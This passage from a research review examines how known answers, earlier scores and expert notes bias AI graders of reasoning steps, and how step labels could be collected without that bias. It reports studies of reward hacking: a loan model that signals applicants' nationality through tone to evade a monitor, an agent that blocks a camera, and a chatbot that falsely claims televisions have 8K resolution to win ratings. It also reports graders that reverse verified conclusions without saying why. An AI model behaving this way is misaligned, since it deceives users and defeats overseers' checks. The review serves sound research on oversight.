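| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The last column matters because the test counts every unchanged verdict as an overlooked flaw, even when the grader chose the muddled solution from the start and was right to keep choosing it after the rewrite. Such cases could explain up to 6 of the 8 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, but at most 14 of the 38 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo also tends to favor a solution because of its place in the prompt. In another of the tests, it changed 37 of every 100 verdicts, beyond chance, when the two answers swapped places. This tendency may explain some of its verdicts in favor of the broken solutions.

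Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models missed between 1% and 12% of the flaws. For the typical model, the probability that the rewritten solution was better fell by 83 percentage points, so the verdicts changed by a wide margin. The graders were much less reliable when the tone changed. When the researchers rewrote a solution to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the five newer language models changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain.

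The low figures for fallacy oversight are good evidence that current AI graders read the reasoning. They are weaker evidence about outcome bias, because testing for that requires comparing the same bad reasoning with a right and a wrong ending. In CALM's test both solutions always end correctly, so the answer gives the grader no reason to prefer either, and we can't tell whether a grader missed a flaw because of the answer or for some other reason. The grader also has to choose the better response overall, counting creativity and level of detail along with accuracy. And unicorn horns are much easier to spot than the cancelled sixes in 16/64, an invalid step that produces a true equation.

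### Does the answer help a model find the error?

In a test by Yeadon and colleagues, a reference answer helped language models detect errors in physics solutions more than it helped them locate those errors.

| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Found no error | 38% | 17% |
| Named the right step | 26% | 38% |
| Named a later step | 21% | 35% |
| Named an earlier step (the remainder) | 15% | 10% |
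| Right step, as a share of cases where the model named one | 42% | 46% |

The models named a step much more often when they were given the answer, but the step they named was right only slightly more often, 46% of the time compared with 42% without the answer. The developer still gets more correct error locations, but also more wrong ones.

Misplaced blame also moved towards the end of the solution, and blame on steps before the real error fell by a third. Research on people suggests the opposite tendency, to blame an early step too quickly. One possible reason for the shift is that a model with the answer works backwards from the wrong final number and stops at the first bad line it finds, which may only repeat an earlier mistake. The averages aren't enough to confirm this.

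The averages also combine the 83 flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer with the 24 that reached the right one, where outcome bias would make a grader more lenient. When given the correct answer, the models passed about 18 of these 107 solutions. Even if all 18 were among the 24 with right answers, the models would still have caught about a quarter of those 24. The true share could be much higher, but the averages don't show whether it rose or fell when the models were given the answer.

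### An earlier score in the prompt

The remaining experiments provide indirect evidence, because the hint that might sway the grader is something other than the final answer. They are still relevant because they show how readily an AI grader substitutes outside information for its own reading.

Systems that revise a text several times often keep earlier scores in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score anchors the next one. Eight models graded the same 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the text and the criteria. In another, it also said that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received earlier. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark.

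Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for two of the Llama models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The size of the earlier score seemed to matter less than its presence. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score to about the same level whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The earlier score may not account for the whole drop, because the prompt also included the attempt number.

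A second experiment used 441 real messages that people had sorted into three categories of compliance with a company's rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when given only the message, and 11.3% when also given the wrong label. On the other 219 messages, showing it an invented wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Nobody told these graders that the earlier scores were random. A real earlier score from a competent grader is evidence about the text, so a small shift towards it would be reasonable, just as a right answer can reasonably raise a grader's confidence in a solution she can't fully check. The experiments show that the scores are not independent, which matters when a developer treats them as separate opinions, but the experiments can't show how much of the shift a careful reader would also have made.

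### An expert's note against the evidence

That justification is weaker for a grader that can run checks. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI graders that judge whether an AI agent completed a task such as repairing software or moving a database. The graders could read the agent's full record, run code, inspect files and query the database. The researchers first had each grader judge every task three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this, but gave the grader a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict.

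The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the set of tasks. In one case, the agent had to migrate 200 database rows. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three other models compare each overturned verdict with the grader's original run. In 67% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for a Claude Opus model, the grader investigated about as thoroughly as before, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then reversed it to match the note. (The paper calls the Opus model 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) Smaller models more often made up evidence or stopped investigating too early. The three classifying models knew the correct verdict, so hindsight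 may have biased them too, and one of them was the same Opus model whose mistakes they were classifying.

The Claude graders changed their verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they investigated longer, although the longer runs may have been the ones on harder tasks. The two open-weight models changed their verdicts less often in longer runs.

Some details of the note suggest how a final answer might affect a grader. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the work had a certain fault swayed it far more than asking it to check for the fault, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". A reference answer is like the stronger notes because it states a fact without hedging. The note also had about twice the effect in the grader's instructions or at the end of the prompt as in the middle of the agent's record. If the same holds for answers, a reference answer that a developer puts next to the problem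 would sway a grader more than the answer at the end of the solution, which is part of the text being graded.

On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false notes that it had succeeded. By analogy, a wrong final answer might make AI graders reject valid steps more often than a right one makes them accept invalid ones. But the exception was software repairs, where the record contained passing tests, a visible sign of success. A right final answer is one too, so the analogy could also support the opposite prediction.

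### Explanations that leave out the cause

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could catch such errors by reading the graders' explanations. It used six models, the newest from 2025. The models chose between two answers to a question, or two pieces of creative writing, and gave a short reason. The researchers added an invented label after each text, for example saying that it dated from 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. Apart from random variation, any change in the choice had to come from the labels.

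On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when the label was 2025 than when it was 1950, and never mentioned the date in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, did mention the date when they judged factual answers, in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Labels that attributed a text to a human, a language model or an expert also changed the models' choices, and the models almost never mentioned these labels in their reasons.

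A grader's explanation that mentions only the algebra is therefore weak evidence that the final answer did not influence the step label. In the longer records of the tool-using graders, one could see a grader reach one conclusion and report another. A one-sentence reason for a step label provides much less evidence of how the grader chose it.

### Do warnings and second looks help?

Two of these studies tried simple remedies, with mixed results.

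| Test | No remedy | Warning to ignore the hint | Reasoning through the criteria, or citing evidence for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score, GPT-4.1 on one summary (change in score) | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.63 |
| Earlier wrong label, GPT-4.1 on 219 messages (change in accuracy, in points) | −7.8 | 0.0 | −5.5 |
| False expert note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (correct verdicts overturned) | 18% | 5% | 16% |

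The warning failed in the case with numerical scores and worked well in the other two. The numerical case covers one model and one text, so it shows only that a warning can fail. Telling the grader to work through the criteria step by step had little effect in any of the three cases, which is evidence against the idea that more reasoning is enough to remove a hint's influence.

The warning also led the grader to correct fewer of its own mistakes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on its own, the expert's note was right, and it led the grader to correct 30% of those verdicts without the warning and 12% with it. Brown and colleagues estimate that only about a third of such corrections came from a better investigation, so many of the corrections the warning prevented were cases of the grader deferring to a note that happened to be right.

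*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results from tests of three models on seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and scholarly citations. When a model had to criticize its own verdict for a given bias and then decide again, its results improved in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. A warning before the verdict improved results in 13 combinations and made them worse in 7.

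Second looks had an advantage except when a false answer came with an invented citation. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose wrongly in 106 such cases. A warning beforehand corrected 62 of these, while self-criticism corrected only 28. In its criticism, the model often recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, yet still judged its verdict unbiased. In this it resembled the people who could not set a result aside once they had learned it.

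Part of the gain from warnings about citations may come from how the test was designed. Yin and colleagues always attached the invented citation to the wrong answer, so a grader that marked down every answer with a citation would score better without judging any better. Lukassen and colleagues also put invented citations on the better answer, and all five of the newer language models they tested became less likely to favor that answer, changing 26 to 35 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. A warning about final answers could likewise make a grader mark down sound steps because they lead to the right result.

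### What carries over from people

AI graders most clearly resemble people in not reporting the result's influence. When Baron and Hershey asked students whether the result had affected their ratings, half believed it had not, although it had. There was no mention of this influence in the AI graders' written reasons either. The comparison is loose, because a model's written reason may not reflect how it reached its verdict, and the students were reporting on their own thinking.

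People also seem to rely less on a result when they can see the process for themselves, and there is some evidence that models do too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) gave models questions with ten options and attached a false claim of authority to a wrong one. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell only from 94% to 91% in mathematics, but from 69% to 52% in history. The random earlier scores likewise had their smallest average effect on reviews of computer code. But a complete check isn't always enough, as shown by the Claude graders that verified the database and then gave it a failing grade anyway. By the definition used here, their error is close to outcome bias, because the note added nothing to what they had already established.

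Hindsight bias is harder to apply to AI graders. A model that grades each solution afresh should not misremember its earlier judgment, because it has none. If the prompt includes an earlier mark, the model can read it exactly but may stay too close to it. A model's estimate of how likely a solution was to succeed might be a counterpart to the human feeling that an error was obvious, but none of these experiments collected such estimates.

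It is still an assumption that a right final answer sways AI graders the way an expert's note does. The note contradicted what the graders could see, whereas a right answer agrees with everything in the solution except the invalid step, so graders have to change their judgment less to accept the step. This would make the answer's influence harder to notice and possibly stronger. But a right answer contains no claim about the step, and a grader that checks the cancellation of the sixes has no authority to defer to.

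The assumption matters for the filter that combines AI graders with rollouts. If the grader also tends to pass invalid steps that lead to the right answer, both will make the same mistake, and the solution will stay in the training data with the invalid step labeled correct.

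## Should graders be kept from seeing the result?

The simplest way to keep a final answer from swaying a grader is to hide it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that problems can arise when approval of a step depends on what followed, but researchers at Princeton have shown that never telling raters the consequences can also cause problems. Both can be right, because the DeepMind argument applies best to steps that a grader can check, and the Princeton one to claims that the grader can't.

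### When approval depends on what followed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from a problem known as reward hacking, in which a model in training earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. They are most worried about hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless and pays off only later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. At step $i$, it favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

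$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{all later rewards}\right],$$

where $s_i$ is the situation and $r$ the immediate reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's chances of success, made without seeing what happens next. A plan that succeeds for reasons the overseer doesn't foresee gets no extra reward.

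The team compared the two methods in three test environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the code's score. The table uses invented pass rates to show how each method credits the test-writing step.

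| Tests the model writes | Weighted score for the tests | Share of them its code passes | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 100% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training therefore favors trivial tests, while MONA neither favors nor discourages them. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that failed on better tests the model had never seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on the unseen tests.

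The second environment was a loan office. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers set the correct decisions so that cash flow predicted them 70% of the time and nationality predicted them every time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh teacher who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113, but when the researchers changed her to an English woman with the same finances, it warned about her "extremely low disposable income". The monitor's penalties were almost zero under both methods. MONA's model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

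The third was a grid where a simple agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera. An agent trained with MONA to look one step ahead did not block the camera, but agents with longer horizons learned to.

The most relevant experiment for grading steps changed only the source of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the AI rater's judgment with the result that a frozen copy of a model got when it finished the task from the rewritten application. The hack came back, with the model again putting nationality into the tone of its summaries. The frozen model responded to the tone, and the approval rewarded the summaries that led to the "correct" decision.

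Rollout labels work this way. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should not depend on observing an action's consequences, and they name *Math-Shepherd* among the methods this rules out. They also rank ways of forming approval from safest to least safe. The right-hand column below gives the nearest equivalent for grading a written solution.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Nearest equivalent for a reasoning step |
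|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | A grader asks whether she could finish from here |
| Predicts how useful the action is, without seeing what the agent does next | A grader reads only the steps so far |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team | A stronger AI grader reads only the steps so far |
| Finishes the task and uses the result | Rollouts from a separate completer |
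| Has the agent finish it in a simulator and uses the result | Rollouts from the model in training |
| Waits for the real result | Labels copied from the final answer |

A grader who reads the steps but also knows the answer falls somewhere between judging the steps alone and judging the answer alone, depending on how much the answer sways her. If she accepts cancelling the sixes in 16/64 because the solution reaches the correct final answer, 3/4, training on her labels rewards the cancellation for the same reason that training on the answer would.

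Hiding the answer from graders isn't enough to prevent this. In the coding and loan tests, both methods used the same step scores, but ordinary training still produced hacks because it passed later rewards back to earlier steps. If a developer hides the result from graders but then trains in the ordinary way, with a separate reward for the right answer, the result still affects how earlier steps are rewarded.

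### What hiding costs

MONA gives up some performance almost by definition, since it doesn't maximize the total reward. In the loan office, it was right about 70% of the time instead of always, and the designers didn't want the extra accuracy. Designers of other systems might want the extra performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so overseers who approved moves in advance would probably have trained the program not to play it.

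The size of the loss depends on the forecasts. The researchers prove that MONA loses nothing if the overseer can predict the value of every action as well as a perfect player could. If the forecasts come from an expert's expected results, the trained model does at least as well as the expert. In the grid world, noisier forecasts made the one-step agent finish the task less reliably, but even with a lot of noise the researchers found a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

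The MONA researchers do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think people can still detect and fix most reward hacking. Their experiments are quite artificial. To leave room for improvement, they told the coding model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They also expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in an auction game, but the agents did not settle on collusion under either method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between the two methods in the grid world and began testing approval that a model learns from data. It did not provide the same independent support for the loan office or coding results.

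Steven Byrnes thinks the cost could be far higher. His essay *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* examines a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, which works roughly like this:

1. The AI thinks in a closed environment, without contact with people or the live internet.
2. When it needs to act outside, it proposes a single step, such as sending an email.
3. For a small share of proposals, people stop and judge how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out.
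4. They use that judgment to train only what the AI did since its previous step.

Byrnes grants that training on audited proposals solves a narrow problem. It doesn't reinforce unnoticed harmful behavior that helps an AI succeed, as training on success would. But he doubts that an AI trained this way could accomplish much. Suppose it is designing an airplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The auditor would have to recognize this as the one useful question among a thousand similar ones, which may require redoing much of the project. The AI may also propose buying a \$225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, and the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure. Byrnes adds that his view depends on what he expects future AI to be like, and that there may be good counterarguments he hasn't found.

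These drawbacks are smaller when the step is a line of mathematics. An auditor of the airplane project lacks the context the AI has built up, but a grader of a written solution has everything that bears on whether a step is valid. Graders still need skill, because a model can learn to write lines that look right only to someone who can't check them. Byrnes expects audited proposals to drift in a similar way, from explanation towards subtle manipulation.

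### When raters should see the consequences

The case for showing results comes from a setting where the rater knows much less than the AI. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that give advice, such as a shop assistant that helps a customer choose a television. Companies often train such chatbots on ratings people give right after the conversation. The rating then depends on what the customer expects to happen, so the chatbot can raise it by making the customer too optimistic.

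In the simulated shop, the chatbot could see a table of prices and features for three products, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, who could buy one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying \$800 when the cheapest suitable option cost \$500 scored 0.625.

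The researchers trained chatbots on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. In one version, the simulated customer compared them straight away. In the other, called hindsight simulation, the customer first learned how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot trained on those ratings admitted that no option met the requirement.

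They then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with half the people assigned to each.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings given in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

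People liked the two chatbots equally at first, so their immediate ratings did not show which one was misleading. The differences after they learned the outcome are large, but they come from a single kind of shopping task. People also tested only the finished chatbots, while a simulated customer gave the ratings used in training. It remains unclear how much a chatbot would improve if it were trained on ratings from people who had seen the consequences.

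According to Liang and colleagues, the simulated outcomes do not have to be accurate, as long as the chatbot's words can't change them. A chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but it gains nothing from this if the outcome comes from a source that hasn't read the conversation.

### Why the two cases fit together

Baron and Hershey's distinction between what the actor knows and what the judge knows explains most of the difference. The chatbot knew the product's features and the customer did not, so the customer learned something relevant about the advice from the outcome. The television's lack of 8K resolution proves that the chatbot's claim was false when it made it. A customer who lowers the rating is reasoning soundly and shows no outcome bias. With a written solution, a competent grader already has what she needs to judge the step, so the final answer adds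 nothing.

This also suggests giving raters the chatbot's product table instead of the outcome. A rater with the table could have caught the false claim immediately. The choice between showing the outcome and showing the table depends on which is easier to obtain. The table is easy to obtain for advice about products, but no such table exists for advice about a career or a medical treatment, and what happens afterwards may be the only evidence.

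The outcome must also measure what the developer wants. It did in the shop, since customers want the feature they asked for. In the loan office, the rigged decisions favored applicants by nationality, so approval based on them rewarded discrimination. A correct final answer only partly measures what developers want, because they also want the steps to be valid.

Whether graders should see the result also depends on how much luck affects it. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so one outcome is enough to judge a claim that it does. But if a chatbot recommends an operation with an 8% risk of death and the patient dies, a rater who sees only that outcome may mark down sound advice, as Baron and Hershey's students did. Showing raters the average of many simulated outcomes would reduce that problem.

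Farquhar and colleagues reply to the hindsight proposal that misleading a customer in one conversation is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't address. They would rather solve it with better oversight at the time of rating, because they expect hindsight feedback to encourage multi-step hacks in systems much more capable than today's. Their frozen-model experiment supports this concern, but the frozen model read text that the trained model had written. The shop's outcomes came from a source the chatbot could not influence, so the experiment is weak evidence against that design.

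### What reduces the bias in people?

When a grader already knows the answer, developers have to try to reduce its influence, and the evidence that this works is mixed. The meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that attempts to reduce hindsight bias had generally failed, but one method reduced it in a realistic setting. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

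Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who listed ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed two. Ten are hard to think of, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely to have gone any other way. A grader who knows that an answer is wrong could therefore write just one reason why a step she suspects might be sound, and a grader who knows that it is right could write just one way a doubtful step might fail. Nobody seems to have tested this on reasoning steps.

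Judging two cases side by side can make outcome bias worse. In a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and colleagues, some people judged both someone who meant well but caused a bad result and someone who acted selfishly but caused a good one, while others judged only one of the two. Those who judged both gave less weight to intentions, contrary to what the researchers expected. Drawing their attention to the intentions before revealing the results helped. Graders who compare two solutions may have the same problem, because the most noticeable difference may be that one answer is right and the other is wrong. The study also supports having graders read the working first, as the syllogism experiments did.

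Courts have long faced this problem. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, people considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Among those who learned that a flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not paying. An instruction meant to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

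Since instructions are unreliable, courts sometimes withhold information instead. American federal courts generally don't allow a repair made after an accident as proof that the defendant was negligent, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. Judges can also hold separate trials on fault and on damages, so that the jury decides who was at fault before it hears how badly someone suffered. But a jury always knows that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial. A developer collecting step labels can withhold the result from graders completely.

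### Labeling from the preceding steps only

The most thorough way to hide a result is to show the grader only the problem and the steps up to the one she is marking. The closest example is in training safety monitors, which are models that check each action an AI agent proposes before the action runs. The monitor has to judge the action without knowing the outcome, so labels that depend on the outcome train it to use information it won't have.

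Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, labeled records of AI agents at work by marking three points in each unsafe record: the first sign of risk, the action that breaks the rules, and the last action at which someone could still prevent the harm. Their procedure has four stages:

1. A language model reads the complete record, including its published "safe" or "unsafe" label, and proposes the three points and a verdict for each step.
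2. A separate model, the verifier, gets only the record up to that step and the proposed verdict. It does not see the published label or the first model's reasoning.
3. The verifier accepts the verdict, revises it with a reason, or rejects it. Its instructions warn of typical errors, such as treating a proposed action as already done or inventing a general risk that nothing in the record supports.
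4. Automatic checks confirm that every quotation comes from the earlier text and that the label doesn't refer to later events.

Hindsight bias should most distort a labeler's judgment of when risk first appeared. Suppose an agent opens a personnel folder, copies a salary list into an email to an outside address, and sends it. The risk becomes visible when the agent copies the list, but a labeler who knows about the leak may feel that opening the folder was already suspicious. To prevent this, labelers are instructed to be conservative about early signs and not to treat harmless information gathering as a violation because of what came later.

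The protection is only partial, because the model that proposes each verdict has read the ending. The verifier then sees the proposal, and AI graders tend to move towards an earlier mark in their prompt. A verifier that labeled the step before seeing the proposal would provide a better check. To test the labels of the last preventable action, Gu and colleagues ranked 14 monitors using those labels and again using the published ones. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.991). That supports the labels for where the harm happens, but not those for the first sign of risk.

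Other recent safety datasets use the ending more freely. For *DreamGuard* (2026), two human reviewers identified the first hazardous action in each record, partly from the consequences that followed. This is reasonable for finding which action caused the harm, but less so for judging what a careful monitor could have known. *JANUS* (2026) split each record at key decision points and had GPT-5.5 label the earlier part as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, which gave 75,180 training examples. "Unsafe" means the earlier part is sufficient evidence that harm will follow. GPT-5.5 also summarized the later part, so the labels are open to hindsight bias if it read that part before labeling.

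According to *Agent MechSuits* (2026), labeling every step of a record that ends in an attack as harmful confuses the purpose of the whole task with the harm of each action, and a monitor trained on those labels can't identify when to intervene. Labeling the preparatory steps as harmless understates the risk. The paper labels only the steps that carry out the attack as harmful, and separately tests whether the monitor can predict upcoming harmful steps. This resembles the distinction in mathematics between a step's validity and its chance of success.

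For a written solution, the grader sees one step at a time, in order, and records a mark before seeing the next. A human grader reads no extra text but can't skim ahead. An AI grader that starts afresh at each step has to reread everything before it, so it reads 55 steps for a ten-step solution rather than 10. The grader sees the last step, which contains the solver's answer, only after marking all the others. Even then the reference answer should stay hidden, since a grader who sees both answers knows whether the solution succeeded.

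Graders may also guess that a solution is wrong if most of the earlier ones were, as was the case in PRM800K. Mixing in more solutions with right answers would make guessing harder, but graders would then spend more time on solutions with fewer errors to find.

The main drawback of hiding the result is lower accuracy when graders misunderstand a problem, which is why ProcessBench and PRM800K showed them the answers. For an olympiad problem, hiding everything could reduce bias in the labels but add errors from graders' confusion.

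### Labeling blind, then revealing the answer

Forensic examiners have a procedure that keeps most of the benefits of both hiding information and revealing it. In sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, the examiner interprets the crime scene sample and records the interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. Otherwise an unclear or incomplete sample may seem to match because the examiner knows what a match would look like. Later versions extend this to other kinds of evidence and let the examiner revise the first interpretation if the record shows what changed.

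For reasoning steps, the procedure could look like this:

1. The grader marks every step without the reference answer, gives a confidence for each mark, and writes a short reason for any doubt.
2. The software locks these marks.
3. The grader sees the reference answer and whether the solution matched it.
4. The grader may change a mark but has to say why.
5. The developer keeps both sets of marks.

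The written reasons show whether a grader based a change on the text or only on the answer. The table gives examples of how a developer could treat these changes when the label is meant to record validity.

| First mark | Mark after seeing the answer | Reason for the change | Label to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | Line 4 drops a minus sign | wrong |
| right | wrong | The answer is wrong and this step looks unusual | right, with low confidence |
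| wrong | right | The inequality does hold, because both sides are positive | right |
| wrong | right | The answer is right, so this must be fine | wrong, with low confidence |

If a grader spends 20 seconds on each of ten steps and another minute reviewing the marks after seeing the answer, the review adds 30% to the grading time. Graders may be reluctant to correct marks they have already recorded, and a grader can invent a plausible reason for a change that was really caused by seeing the answer. A second grader who hasn't seen the answer can check the reason, which takes extra work only for the marks that changed.

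With an AI grader, a developer can run the two stages as separate requests and leave the first mark out of the second request to avoid anchoring. Some differences between the two marks will then be random, so the developer should also repeat the first request to see how often its mark changes.

A less obvious problem is that graders look again when the answer is wrong and usually don't when it is right. Suppose graders catch 70% of invalid steps without seeing the answer, and a second look catches half of the rest. If they look again only when the answer is wrong, they will catch 85% of the invalid steps in those solutions but only 70% in solutions with right answers. Even if every step marked invalid contains a real error, graders are more likely to miss an invalid step when it leads to the right answer, and training on the labels will reward such steps. To avoid this, graders should recheck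 solutions with right answers as often as those with wrong answers.
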